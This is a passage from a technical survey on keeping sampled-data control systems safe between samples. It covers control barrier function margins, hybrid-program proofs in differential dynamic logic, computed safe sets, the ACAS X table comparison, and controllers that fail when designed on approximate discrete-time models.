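Breeden and colleagues then add a second obstacle, which leaves the unicycle a corridor 0.3 units wide. The unicycle drives through with either the local or the global second-derivative margin, but it stops before the gap with the local reachable-set margin, the best of the other margins. The vehicle and sampling rate are the same in each case, so the difference comes from how the margin is derived.

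### When no command meets the condition

A stricter condition may leave the filter with nothing to choose from. Breeden and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the second-derivative filter. Suppose there are positive numbers Γ and m such that in every safe state some permitted command achieves

dh/dt ≥ −Γh + m.

The number m is spare authority, the amount by which the actuators can outdo the ordinary condition. If M also bounds the second derivative over the whole safe set, a command that meets the stricter condition exists in every safe state whenever

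T ≤ min(γ/Γ, 2m/M).

The second limit is that the spare authority m must be at least the margin MT/2. For instance, if a separate speed limit keeps the mass below 8 metres per second, full braking always gives dh/dt ≥ 10 − 8 = 2, so m is 2. With M = 10, the sampling period T can then be up to 0.4 seconds. At that period, a mass moving at 8 metres per second with h = 0 needs the full push of −10.

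If the mass is allowed to travel at 10 metres per second, there is no spare control authority at h = 0, and the theorem gives no usable sampling period. A better margin wouldn't change this, because it results from the brakes and the choice of h. The theorem also covers only one safety function. With two, each can allow some commands even when no command satisfies both.

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) study conflicts of this kind in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*. They consider vehicles that must avoid obstacles and reach a target by a deadline. They express the second requirement as a circle that shrinks around the target and must always contain the vehicle. Both requirements need high-order functions like the one for the mass, and the second also changes with time.

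Their condition asks that h at the next sample be at least what the continuous-time condition would have left of it. With α(h) = λh, that is h_k e^(−λT). Written in terms of the rate at the sample, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −((1 − e^(−λT))/T) h_k + MT/2,

which has the same form as the second-derivative condition of Breeden and colleagues with γ = 1 − e^(−λT). What is new is the extension to high-order and time-varying functions, and a slack variable ω between 0 and 1 that multiplies e^(−λT). The optimizer pays a penalty for moving ω away from 1. In their tests λ is 2 and T is 0.1, so γ is 0.18 at ω = 1 and rises to 1 at ω = 0. The filter can therefore let h fall more than five times as fast when it has to, and the safety proof still holds because it needs only γ ≤ 1.

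In the main test, a unicycle starts 3 units to the left of an obstacle of radius 1 and has 5 seconds to reach a target on the far side. Liu and colleagues try four starting headings. An ordinary high-order filter, which checks the untightened condition at the samples, sends the vehicle across the obstacle's edge when it starts pointing at the obstacle or 15 degrees to the side. The tightened condition without slack eventually leaves no permitted command at all four headings, twice because of the safety requirement and twice because of the deadline. With slack, the vehicle avoids the obstacle and reaches the target every time.

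The slack doesn't guarantee that a command exists, because it acts on a term proportional to h_k. As h_k approaches zero, that term vanishes but the margin MT/2 remains, so the filter still depends on spare control authority near the limit. The safety guarantee also needs a true upper bound for M. To save time, Liu and colleagues estimate M from the largest value at three to five points in the interval. This estimate can miss the true maximum unless the filter adds their correction for the gaps between points.

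### Comparing h at successive samples

The filters so far act on the rate of change of h at a sample. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems...*, predict the next sampled state instead and require

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ h(x_k) − β(h(x_k)) + δ,

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 that is never larger in size than its argument. If h(x_k) is non-negative, this makes h(x_{k+1}) at least δ.

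The buffer δ covers the time between samples. If h can't change faster than L, δ = LT is enough to keep the system safe at all times. The condition for a purely discrete-time system has the same form but omits δ, so it guarantees safety only at the samples.

The method needs no derivatives of h, so it can use h = 10 − position directly. This works because a held push changes the next position by uT²/2, even though it can't change the velocity instantly. The prediction must include that term. An Euler step omits it, so the command drops out of the condition. Tan and colleagues show that, in general, the command appears in the condition if the order of the Runge–Kutta method is at least the number of times one must differentiate h before the command appears. The filter can also handle limits that depend on the command. In one simulation, it keeps a wheeled robot from rolling over on uneven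 ground, where the risk depends on the product of commanded speed and turning rate.

The other simulation is a double integrator with the same position limit of 10 and the same maximum push of 10, sampled every 0.1 seconds. It starts at position zero with a velocity of 2 and a nominal command of zero, so without the filter it would coast past the limit. The filter stops it in time with a buffer of δ = 0.01. But at a velocity of 2, h changes by 0.2 in one sampling period, so the theorem requires a buffer of at least 0.2, twenty times the buffer used here.

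Such a small buffer works because, by the curvature bound, h can fall at most 0.0125 below the smaller of two successive samples with this push and period. If both samples are at least 0.01, the mass can pass the limit by at most 0.0025. A buffer of 0.0125 would keep the mass from passing the limit at all.

Tan and colleagues call h a zero-order control barrier function only if every state has a command that satisfies the condition. The position limit alone doesn't meet this requirement. If the mass is at 9.9 metres and moving outward at 8 metres per second, it still reaches 10.65 metres after 0.1 seconds of full braking. The method avoids derivatives, but the mass must still start braking early enough, so the designer has to choose β, or h itself, to account for the stopping distance.

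### Pushing harder, or updating sooner

Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, leave the filter's condition alone and adjust its output. They add a term to the command:

u = u_filter + (1/ε) (∇h(x)·g(x))ᵀ.

The added term points in the direction that raises h fastest, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. The hold also keeps this term fixed, so it becomes outdated during the interval, and the proof has to show that it still outweighs the total error at the end. This works if T is short enough and ∇h·g is nonzero everywhere on the boundary of the safe set, because no command has an immediate effect on h where ∇h·g is zero.

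For the mass, ∇h·g is −1, so the added term is a constant inward push of 1/ε. With α(h) = h and T = 0.1, the bound from Bahati and colleagues requires this push to be at least 3.2 metres per second squared if total commands stay within 10. That is close to the Lipschitz margin of 3.4 and more than six times the second-derivative margin. They acknowledge that their bound is conservative and its constants are hard to find in practice.

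An event-triggered filter avoids the fixed sampling period. It monitors dh/dt plus a slightly relaxed α(h) under the current command, and issues a new command when the sum reaches zero. The designer doesn't need to know the constants, because the plant's actual motion determines when to update. The theorem for fixed periods still shows that the updates can't come arbitrarily close together. But the monitor has to follow the state continuously. If it samples the state instead, the trigger can come late, and the designer needs a margin for that delay.

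In a simulated cruise control test, a car with a target speed of 22 metres per second follows another travelling at about 14. When the car starts exactly on the safety boundary, it violates the safety limit with the unadjusted filter at every sampling frequency tried. The adjusted filter keeps the car safe from that start. In a second test, where the car starts inside the safe set, it still violates the limit with the adjusted filter at the lower frequencies.

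### Settling for approximate safety

All these margins reduce performance, and Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions via Approximate Discrete Time Models* that the loss can be too great. The stricter conditions depend on constants that are hard to estimate, and overestimates make the plant behave very conservatively. The usual remedy is to sample extremely fast, which may be impractical and may excite unmodeled vibrations. Taylor and colleagues add that at high sampling rates a violation between samples can be inconsequential, or even too small to detect.

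They ask instead for practical safety. For any tolerance R, however small, there must be a sampling period below which the sampled states always stay within a distance R of the safe set. The definition places no requirement on the time between samples. Their filter resembles the zero-order one without its buffer:

h(predicted x_{k+1}) ≥ h(x_k) − Tα(h(x_k)).

The prediction can come from an approximate model. Taylor and colleagues prove that the real plant is practically safe if the model's error over one step shrinks faster than the step length and h meets some regularity conditions. Every Runge–Kutta method they consider, including Euler's method, meets this error condition on a bounded region with bounded commands.

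They test the filter on single and double inverted pendulums with eleven sampling periods each, from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds for the single pendulum and from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds for the double. For each period, they simulate 10 seconds from at least hundreds of starting states and record the greatest distance from the safe set. Once the period is short enough, this distance falls as the period shrinks.

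Their case is strong when the physical tolerance is known and larger than any violation that can occur within one period. With samples 0.01 seconds apart, for example, the mass on the track can go at most an eighth of a millimetre past its position limit between two safe samples, which would harm few machines. If the plant's speed is bounded near the safe set, practical safety at the samples also implies a slightly looser version for all times, because the state can't travel far in one period.

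But the theorem guarantees only that a short enough period exists. To check whether 0.01 seconds is short enough for a tolerance of one millimetre, the designer needs bounds on the plant's motion and the model's error, the kind of constants that Taylor and colleagues wanted to avoid. Simulation can suggest an answer for the states it covers. If touching the limit is already an accident, as in a collision, the designer has to move the limit inward by the tolerance, which reintroduces a margin.

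Bahati and colleagues use the term "practical safety" for a stronger guarantee. They prove that an ordinary filter keeps h ≥ −d at all times, including between samples, and that d can be as small as desired if T is short enough.

Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, give a bound of this type for electricity grids, where a frequency more than 0.5 hertz from its nominal value can cause protective equipment to disconnect. Their filter adjusts the reference signals that operators send to generators. These signals pass through several layers of control before they affect frequency or voltage, so the safety functions are of high order. Each layer of such a function has its own α, and with linear choices α_i(s) = γ_i s they prove that

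h ≥ −LT/(γ₁γ₂⋯γ_r)

at all times. Here r is the number of layers, and L bounds how fast the left side of the filter's final condition can change while the command is constant. The possible violation is proportional to the sampling period, and the formula states it in advance.

The bound can be much larger than the actual violation. For the mass, using two layers with h = 10 − position and both gains equal to 1 gives the same filter as h = 10 − position − velocity with α(h) = h. At speeds of up to 10 metres per second, L is 30, so with T = 0.1 the bound allows the mass to go 3 metres past the limit. Solving the motion exactly shows that the mass never passes the limit at any sampling period up to 0.6 seconds. Raising both gains lowers the bound, but only toward 1 metre. A grid operator with a band of half a hertz would have to check that the bound on the violation is small compared with the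 band, or set the filter's limits further inside the band.

The other 2026 design gives no bound for the time between updates. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) protects robots from moving obstacles that they can't yet see, such as a vehicle behind a building. The filter allows for a hidden obstacle anywhere in the blind region, moving in any direction at up to a known speed. It requires that a prepared backup maneuver, such as braking, would keep the robot clear of every place the obstacle could reach. A control barrier condition limits the present command so that this maneuver remains available.

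The invariance theorem behind this condition applies to a controller that satisfies the condition at every moment and whose command varies continuously with the state. It doesn't cover a computer that solves the quadratic program once and then holds the resulting command, even if the filter carefully accounts for the obstacle's motion. The backup maneuver raises the same problem, because the robot must stay clear at every moment of the predicted maneuver. A program that checks the prediction at separate instants needs one margin for the gaps between those instants and another for the time it holds the command.

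## Can a proof cover continuous time from the start?

A safety filter starts from a condition on the command and adds a margin for the time the command is held. A designer can instead start from a model that contains both the continuous motion and the periodic controller, and prove them safe together. A purely continuous-time model is not enough because, as Mitchell (2016) points out, it ignores the periodic nature of feedback.

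### Programs that contain differential equations

Differential dynamic logic, developed by André Platzer, describes such a system as a hybrid program. A hybrid program has assignments, tests and loops like ordinary code, but one of its statements can be a differential equation:

{ x' = f(x, u) & Q }

Here x' is the rate of change of x. The state follows the equation for any length of time, including zero, as long as the condition Q stays true. Q is the evolution domain. The controller and the plant together form the program (ctrl; plant)*, where the star means that the loop can repeat any number of times. The formula

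p → [(ctrl; plant)*] h ≥ 0

means that if p is true at the start, h ≥ 0 after every possible run of the program. The differential equation may stop at any moment, so every state along the path is the end of some run. The formula therefore expresses all-time safety.

KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover, checks proofs of such formulas. The main step is usually to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every pass of the loop, and implies h ≥ 0. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies this approach to the driving software Autoware. It models a waypoint-following vehicle as a loop of control steps and continuous motion, and expresses the vehicle's safety and liveness requirements as formulas of the logic.

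The evolution domain also determines when the controller can act. Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays*, illustrates this with a bouncing ball that must never rise above a height of 5. A paddle can knock the ball back down when it is between 4 and 5. If the domain requires only that the ball stay above the floor, the ball can rise past the paddle's range before the controller runs. Adding "height ≤ 5" to the domain makes the safety formula provable, but only because the model then excludes greater heights, whatever the paddle does. Platzer calls this model trivially safe and warns that physics is "unpleasantly non-negotiable".

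His corrected model has two copies of the equation, one for heights up to 5 and one for heights of 5 and above. The ball can rise past 5, but the controller can always act first. The paddle must hit the ball only when the ball is rising, because a second hit would send it back up. With that rule, the proof works, using the invariant that the height is between 0 and 5 and that a ball at exactly 5 is not rising.

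This is an event-triggered model, which assumes that the controller runs as soon as an event occurs. A sampled controller can't guarantee that. A time-triggered model uses a clock, t, instead. The program sets t to zero before the differential equation, lets it grow at a rate of 1, and adds t ≤ ε to the domain. The controller then runs at least once every ε seconds, but may receive no information between runs. Platzer (2018) notes in *Reactions & Delays* that these delays complicate both the control logic and the safety argument.

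Platzer's time-triggered version of the ball, with ε = 1, shows why. The paddle rule that worked before now fails, because the ball can pass through the paddle's range between two runs of the controller. Suppose gravity is 10 metres per second squared and the controller runs when the ball is at 3.9 metres, rising at 6 metres per second. The ball is too low to hit, so the controller does nothing. The ball then rises to 5.7 metres and falls back to 4.9 metres by the next run, one second after the first. Because the ball is now falling, the controller again does nothing.

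### The free distance a car needs

A car approaching an obstacle shows how to correct a time-triggered controller. Let d be the free distance ahead and v the car's speed. The car can accelerate at up to A and brake at b, and the controller runs at least once every ε seconds. Its program is

```
( if d ≥ D(v) then a := any value from −b to A
  else a := −b;
  t := 0;
  { d' = −v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε } )*
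```

The distance D(v) has to be long enough for the car to accelerate fully until the controller next runs and still stop in time. In ε seconds, the car covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Stopping from that speed takes (v + Aε)²/(2b). The sum is

D(v) = εv + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b).

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

D(v) = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The first term is the car's stopping distance if it brakes now. The rest is added because the controller may be unable to react for up to ε seconds. It covers the distance the car travels before the controller next runs and the extra braking distance it needs because it may have sped up. The table gives these distances for a car moving at 20 metres per second, with A = 2 and b = 5 metres per second squared.

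| Control period ε (s) | Travel before next decision (m) | Extra braking distance (m) | D(v) (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 42.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 54.4 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 8.4 | 69.4 |

An event-triggered controller could wait to brake until the free distance is exactly 40 metres. If a controller that runs once per second used the same rule, the car could accelerate for a full second from just over 40 metres. It would then be about 19 metres from the obstacle, moving at 22 metres per second, and would hit it at about 17 metres per second even with full braking.

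The invariant for the proof is d ≥ v²/(2b), which means the car can still stop. If the controller brakes, d and v²/(2b) shrink at the same rate, so the invariant stays true. If it chooses another acceleration, the most dangerous case is full acceleration for the whole period, which D(v) is defined to cover. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, d ≥ 0 at every moment. If the free distance is less than D(v) and the invariant holds, the car can still stop, but it has to brake immediately.

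Like the braking car in the world-model example, this car is closest to the obstacle at the end of each interval, so checking the samples alone would be enough to detect a collision. The extra distance therefore covers only the delay. The ball, however, can rise above the limit and fall back below it before the next sample. The same kind of proof works for both because the formula refers to every state along the path.

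An engineer can reuse an event-triggered proof for a time-triggered controller. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (2024) notes that event-triggered systems are easier to verify but less realistic. It gives rules for showing that one program refines another, meaning that every run of the first is also a run of the second. If the time-triggered program refines the event-triggered one, anything true after every run of the event-triggered program is also true after every run of the time-triggered one. For the car, the engineer would have to show that the controller always runs before the free distance falls below v²/(2b). The braking formula is still necessary, but the rest of the proof can be reused. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) turns this into a general transformation, so an engineer can first find a safe event-triggered design and then adapt its proof to a time-triggered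 controller.

### Computing which states a held command can protect

In the car example, a person supplied the controller's rule and the invariant. *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems* (Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues, 2013) instead computes the safe states and derives the controller from them. A state is safe if some sequence of held commands keeps the plant within its limits at every moment up to a chosen time, whatever the disturbance does. Each command stays constant over a sampling period, but the disturbance can change at any moment.

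Their algorithm treats the held command as an extra state variable that doesn't change during the period. It finds every pair of state and command that keeps the plant within its limits for the whole period under every possible disturbance. A state is safe for one period if it belongs to at least one such pair. The algorithm then repeats the calculation with the set of these states as the new limit to find the states that are safe for two periods, and so on. If the set stops shrinking, the plant can stay safe indefinitely from any state in it.

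A controller with continuous feedback has to restrict its commands only at the boundary of the safe set, because it can react as soon as the state gets there. A sampled controller has to restrict them earlier, so Mitchell and colleagues divide the safe set into an inner region, where every command is safe for the next period, and a surrounding band, where only some are. The safe set can also be smaller than with continuous feedback, because some states stay safe only if the command changes before the next sample.

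The size of the reduction depends on the plant. Mitchell and colleagues note that sampling makes little difference for an ordinary double integrator, because the best braking command stays constant until the mass stops.

They therefore test a mass whose response to a push depends on its position p:

dv/dt = cos(2πp) u, with |u| ≤ 1.

The push that slows the mass down changes sign every half unit of distance. Continuous feedback can switch the push each time, but a held command stays fixed for the whole sampling period. At the speed limit of 2, the mass moves 0.2 units in a period of 0.1 and 0.6 in a period of 0.3, so in the longer period a held push can brake the mass at first and then accelerate it. In a period of 1, the mass passes through two full cycles of the cosine, and the effects of the push nearly cancel. Mitchell and colleagues compute the sets for all three periods and find that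 the mass becomes increasingly uncontrollable as the period grows.

The algorithm can also reject safe states. In one example, a point moves steadily downward while the controller chooses its sideways speed, between −1 and 1. The point has to stay inside a Y-shaped corridor, and the sampling period is 2. From (4, 4), moving left at full speed for two periods and then straight down keeps the point inside the corridor forever. But halfway through the second period, the point passes through (1, 1). A controller that sampled there would have no safe command to hold for the next 2 time units, so the algorithm removes (1, 1) and eventually (4, 4).

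The benefit of this caution is that the controller still has a safe command if a sample arrives early, because the algorithm requires the state to remain in the computed set throughout the period. An infinite-horizon set computed for a period of 2 is also safe with irregular sampling, as long as no gap between samples exceeds 2. The time-triggered car has the same protection because its clock condition is t ≤ ε rather than t = ε. By contrast, a start at (4, 4) is safe only if the samples arrive on schedule.

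The amount of computation depends mainly on how the algorithm represents the sets. One version solves a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation whose solution marks the boundary of the set, on a grid of states. This works for nonlinear plants, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 200 grid points per variable, two variables need 40,000 points and six need 64 trillion. The command adds less computation because it stays constant during each calculation, so the algorithm can try a few commands separately. Mitchell and colleagues found that three to seven commands were enough in their examples, which reduced the computing time from hours to seconds.

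The other version represents the sets by ellipsoids. The computation it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions, but it applies only to linear plants and gives smaller sets, which can be empty even when the true set is not. It computes each sampling period in substeps, so the plant could still leave the limits and return within a substep. The algorithm prevents this by shrinking the limits before the first calculation.

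An algorithm that has been proved correct can still give an unsafe result if the computer only approximates its steps. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their grid software doesn't guarantee that the computed set lies inside the true one. They chose it because it was convenient and had been accurate in practice. Methods that do provide this guarantee exist, but they are less accurate. Rounding errors could also undermine the ellipsoidal version's guarantee.

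Later methods for linear plants handle more variables. Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin's *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) proves that its approximation of the safe set is correct and converges, and demonstrates it on a twelve-dimensional problem of keeping an aircraft within its flight limits. *Computing Safe Sets of Linear Sampled-Data Systems* first computes a set in which the plant can stay safe forever, then a larger set from which a controller can safely steer the plant into the first. Its tests include a platoon of vehicles. These calculations use particular numbers for the plant and the sampling period, whereas the proof for the car covers every value of A, b and ε.

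### Temporal logic over sampled signals

Some requirements involve more than staying inside a safe set. A robot may have to reach a charging station within ten seconds and then stay there for two. Signal temporal logic expresses these requirements by applying operators such as "always" and "eventually", each with a time window, to conditions like h ≥ 0. Software often evaluates the requirements only at the samples. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016), for example, defines the logic over sampled signals and notes that conclusions about continuous time need further conditions on the signal and the sampling.

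Fainekos and Pappas (2007) introduced a way to supply these conditions for a related logic in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*. If the signal's dynamics meet certain conditions and the samples satisfy the requirement robustly, the continuous signal satisfies it too. Their *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* develops the underlying measure of robustness, which is a number rather than a true-or-false result.

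For the condition h ≥ 0, the robustness is h itself. For "always", it is the smallest value in the time window, for "eventually" the largest, and for two requirements joined by "and" the smaller of the two. Positive robustness means that the signal satisfies the requirement. If every h in a requirement differs by at most c between two signals, their robustness also differs by at most c, because taking a minimum or maximum can't enlarge the difference. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a property of this kind for bounded continuous signals.

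In a simple version of the sampling result, each sample represents the half period on either side of it. If no h changes faster than L, its value at any moment differs from its value at the nearest sample by at most LT/2. The real signal therefore satisfies the requirement if the step-shaped signal formed from the samples has robustness greater than LT/2. For the requirement "always h ≥ 0", this condition is the rate bound again.

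Suppose that, at some moment in the next ten seconds, the mass must be within half a metre of zero and then stay there for two seconds. The alternating force puts the mass at zero at every sample, so its sampled robustness is 0.5 metres, the highest possible score, but the mass leaves the zone between every two samples. Its speed reaches 4 metres per second and the samples are one second apart, so the sampled robustness would have to exceed 2 metres to prove that the mass meets the requirement between samples. With samples every 0.1 seconds and the same top speed, the robustness only has to exceed 0.2 metres, so the proof works if the samples stay less than 0.3 metres from zero for the two seconds.

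A requirement only to reach the zone needs no margin, because if the mass is there at a sample within the time window, it has been there in continuous time too. Requirements that refer to the timing of other events need more care. If a valve must close within one second of an alarm, and the alarm starts just after a sample, software that starts counting at the next sample could allow almost one sampling period too much. It could also miss a brief alarm entirely. So the designer has to tighten the time limit as well as the limit on h, and needs to know how short an alarm can be. The main results of *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (Furia and Rossi, 2009) apply only to formulas that don't nest temporal operators.

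The margin also applies to one signal at a time. To cover every possible motion of a plant, an engineer must still show that every sampled signal the plant can produce has enough robustness and that L is valid for all of them.

### Comparing aircraft advisories with proved safe regions

ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration, is an optimized discrete-time design that engineers have compared with a continuous-time proof. It advises a pilot to climb, descend, or avoid doing one of the two, and can issue a new advisory every second. Its designers modeled encounters as a Markov decision process, which moves in steps and assigns probabilities to what happens next. They used this model to optimize a table that scores each advisory for about 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories.

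In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compare this table with regions they proved safe in continuous time. The aircraft must never be within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (about 30 metres) vertically at the same time. If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, they work out the lowest path the aircraft can follow while complying. On this path, the aircraft accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity until it reaches the required rate, then climbs steadily. Every other compliant path is at least as high, so an intruder that stays below or to the side of the forbidden zone around this path is safe. They proved this for every moment of the encounter with the KeYmaera prover.

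They call a point in the table a counterexample if its advisory fails this test but another advisory would pass. If the pilot takes three seconds to respond, 15.2 billion points, or 2.3 per cent, are counterexamples. With an immediate response, the share is 2.4 per cent. The remaining points include those where no advisory passes, so not all of them are safe.

Sampling could cause such discrepancies. At the highest closing speed in the table, 2,500 feet per second, an intruder crosses the 1,000-foot width of the forbidden zone in 0.4 seconds, so a model that checked the separation only once per second could miss the crossing. But the discrepancies that Jeannin and colleagues examine in detail have other causes. The last row of the table comes from their longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016).

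| Advisory in the table | What goes wrong | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | The aircraft would have crossed the intruder's altitude safely, but levels off into its path | Mainly an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table |
| Do not climb | The pilot climbs faster for three seconds before complying | Pilot delay and worst-case behavior during it |
| None | The pilot climbs toward a descending intruder that is already close | One-second wait for an advisory |
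| None | The aircraft are about seven seconds from conflict, and the pilot responds too late | One-second wait plus three-second pilot delay |
| Maintain descent | The intruder descends from above, and even the strongest descent advisory can't avoid it | The descent limit; climbing would have worked |

In two of these cases, the one-second interval between advisories contributes by delaying the reaction, as in the car example. None of the five involves a near collision that the table missed because it occurred between two time steps. The comparison doesn't rule out such cases, because it changes several assumptions at once. Isolating the effect of checking only at time steps would require running the same encounters with the same pilot behavior and comparing checks once per second with checks at every moment.

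Many counterexamples also reflect a deliberate design choice. To avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily, ACAS X may issue a mild advisory first and strengthen it later, but the first comparison assumes that the pilot follows each advisory forever. The 2016 study therefore also accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. This reduces the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Not all of these are dangerous, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The comparison still helped the designers, who began improving the system's timing estimates after the first case in the table.

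The comparison still leaves gaps between samples, but in the space of possible encounters rather than in time. It checks only the points stored in the table, while in flight ACAS X interpolates between them. An advisory can have the best score in the middle of a cell without being the best at any corner. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

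The continuous-time proof also assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the system knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the first assumption by modeling the encounter as a game in which the two pilots make separate decisions that may interfere with each other.

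## Does the discrete-time model describe the plant at all?

A continuous-time proof starts from the plant's differential equation, while a discrete-time proof starts from a transition map that may not match the plant's own. According to Nešić and Postoyan, engineers obtain nonlinear discrete-time models either by discretizing a known equation or by fitting a model to measurements taken at the samples. Discretization usually gives only an approximate map. A fitted map can match several different plants equally well, or match no continuous-time plant with the same state. A correct proof about such a map may therefore not apply to the plant.

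### A controller that works only on the Euler model

Nešić and Teel (2004), in *A framework for stabilization of nonlinear sampled-data systems*, give an example from a 1999 conference paper they wrote with Petar Kokotović. The plant is the triple integrator, whose command u sets how fast the acceleration changes. With position p, velocity v and acceleration a, its Euler model is

p_{k+1} = p_k + Tv_k, v_{k+1} = v_k + Ta_k, a_{k+1} = a_k + Tu_k.

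The controller

u_k = −p_k/T³ − 3v_k/T² − 3a_k/T

brings this model to rest at zero in three steps, from any starting state and for every sampling period T.

The exact discretization has extra terms. It adds T²a/2 + T³u/6 to the next position and T²u/2 to the next velocity. If the state is written as (p, Tv, T²a), the period T cancels out, and the exact plant with this controller multiplies the state at every step by

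```
[  5/6   1/2    0  ]
[ −1/2  −1/2  −1/2 ]
[ −1    −3    −2   ]
```

The poles of this system are the roots of 3z³ + 5z² − 7z + 2 = 0. Two of them have an absolute value of about 0.5, so their motions die away. The third is about −2.644, so its motion changes sign and grows by a factor of 2.644 at every step. The table shows the positions in metres for a mass that starts at rest, 1 metre from its target.

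| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact plant | 1 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.54 | −0.41 | 1.65 | −4.07 | 10.9 | −28.7 |

These positions are the same for every sampling period. A shorter period only makes the mass reach them sooner. The mass is 28.7 metres away after 8 seconds if T is 1 second, and after 0.08 seconds if T is 0.01 seconds, provided the actuator can deliver the commands.

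The failure comes from the size of the commands. The Euler model omits the term T³u/6 from the position. This term would shrink much faster than the step T if u were bounded, but u contains −p/T³, so the omitted term contains −p/6 however small T is.

This divergence is at least visible in the samples. Nešić, Teel and Kokotović (1999), in *Sufficient conditions for stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear systems via discrete-time approximations*, give a double-integrator example in which the measured position looks fine. Their controller is u = −p/T − 2v/T, and the Euler model converges to zero with it for every T below 1. On the exact plant, the same controller gives

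p_{k+1} = (1 − T/2)p_k, v_{k+1} = −p_k − v_k.

The sampled position decays to zero, but the velocity eventually reverses at every sample. Once the position is near zero, the command is −2v/T, which is the alternating force that hides the motion of the mass on the track. If the mass starts at rest at 1 metre and T is 0.1, it ends up swinging about 1.3 centimetres to each side between samples, indefinitely, even though the stability proof for the Euler model is valid.

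### Conditions that rule this out

Nešić and colleagues prove that a controller designed on an approximate model also works on the exact one, for short enough sampling periods, if three conditions hold. Both maps include the controller.

- **Consistency:** in any bounded region, the two maps differ over one step by at most Tρ(T), where ρ(T) goes to zero as T does.
- **Uniform stability:** the approximate model has a Lyapunov function V_T, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. It falls by at least Tα(‖x‖) at every step, and the function α and the upper and lower bounds on V_T are the same for all short periods.
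- **Uniform continuity:** in any bounded region away from the target, V_T changes by at most M per unit of distance, with the same M for all short periods.

In the proof, one step of the approximate model lowers V_T by at least Tα(‖x‖), and replacing the model's next state with the exact one raises V_T by at most MTρ(T). Since ρ(T) goes to zero, the decrease is larger than the increase for small T, except very close to the target. The exact sampled state therefore converges to within any chosen distance R of the target, if T is small enough for that R and for the set of starting states. If the commands also stay bounded as T shrinks, the result holds between samples too.

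Both integrator examples violate consistency. The triple integrator's position error doesn't shrink with the step T, and the double integrator's error, T|p/2 + v|, shrinks only as fast as T. A designer can check consistency without knowing the exact map by comparing the approximate model with the Euler model and bounding the plant's rate of change under the controller's commands.

Nešić and Teel give two more examples to show that the other two conditions also matter. For the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u, they choose a command that multiplies the state of an approximate model by 1 − T²/2 at each step. The same command multiplies the plant's actual state by e^T − T − T²/2, which is greater than 1 for every T > 0. With T = 0.1, the two factors are 0.995 and 1.00017. The model converges at a rate of only about T/2 per second, which approaches zero as T shrinks, so a very small modeling error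 is enough to turn convergence into growth.

In their last example, the controller moves the model's state to the next whole number closer to zero. From 2.5 the model goes to 2, then 1, then 0. On the exact plant, a small error leaves the state slightly above 2 after the first step. The next whole number down is then 2 again, so the state never gets below 2. No continuous Lyapunov function exists for this model, and any error of this kind, however small, destroys its stability.

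Nešić, Loría and colleagues (2008), in *On stability of sets for sampled-data nonlinear inclusions*, replace the Lyapunov function with a direct bound on the model's trajectories, together with a limit on the error accumulated over many steps. They point out that the conclusion can fail if either condition does not hold.

If the conditions hold, a better approximation can be worth the effort. Nešić and colleagues simulate the plant dx/dt = x³ + u with three controllers. They design two from approximate discrete-time models. They design the third in continuous time and hold its commands constant between samples. The table gives the largest starting distance from zero at which each controller still brings the plant to rest.

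| Sampling period | Euler model | Second-order model | Continuous-time design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.1 | 21 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.55 |

In the Euler model, the first controller gives x_{k+1} = (1 − T)x_k, which converges from every starting state at all four periods, so the limits in the table apply only to the plant.

For the continuous-time approach, Nešić and Teel report a theorem in *Sampled-data control of nonlinear systems* that holds between samples as well as at them. If the continuous controller keeps the effect of disturbances bounded, the sample-and-hold version does too, up to a small extra error, provided sampling is fast enough. The practical-safety theorem of Taylor and colleagues uses a similar consistency condition, and like all these theorems, it guarantees only that a short enough sampling period exists.

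### Two plants with the same samples

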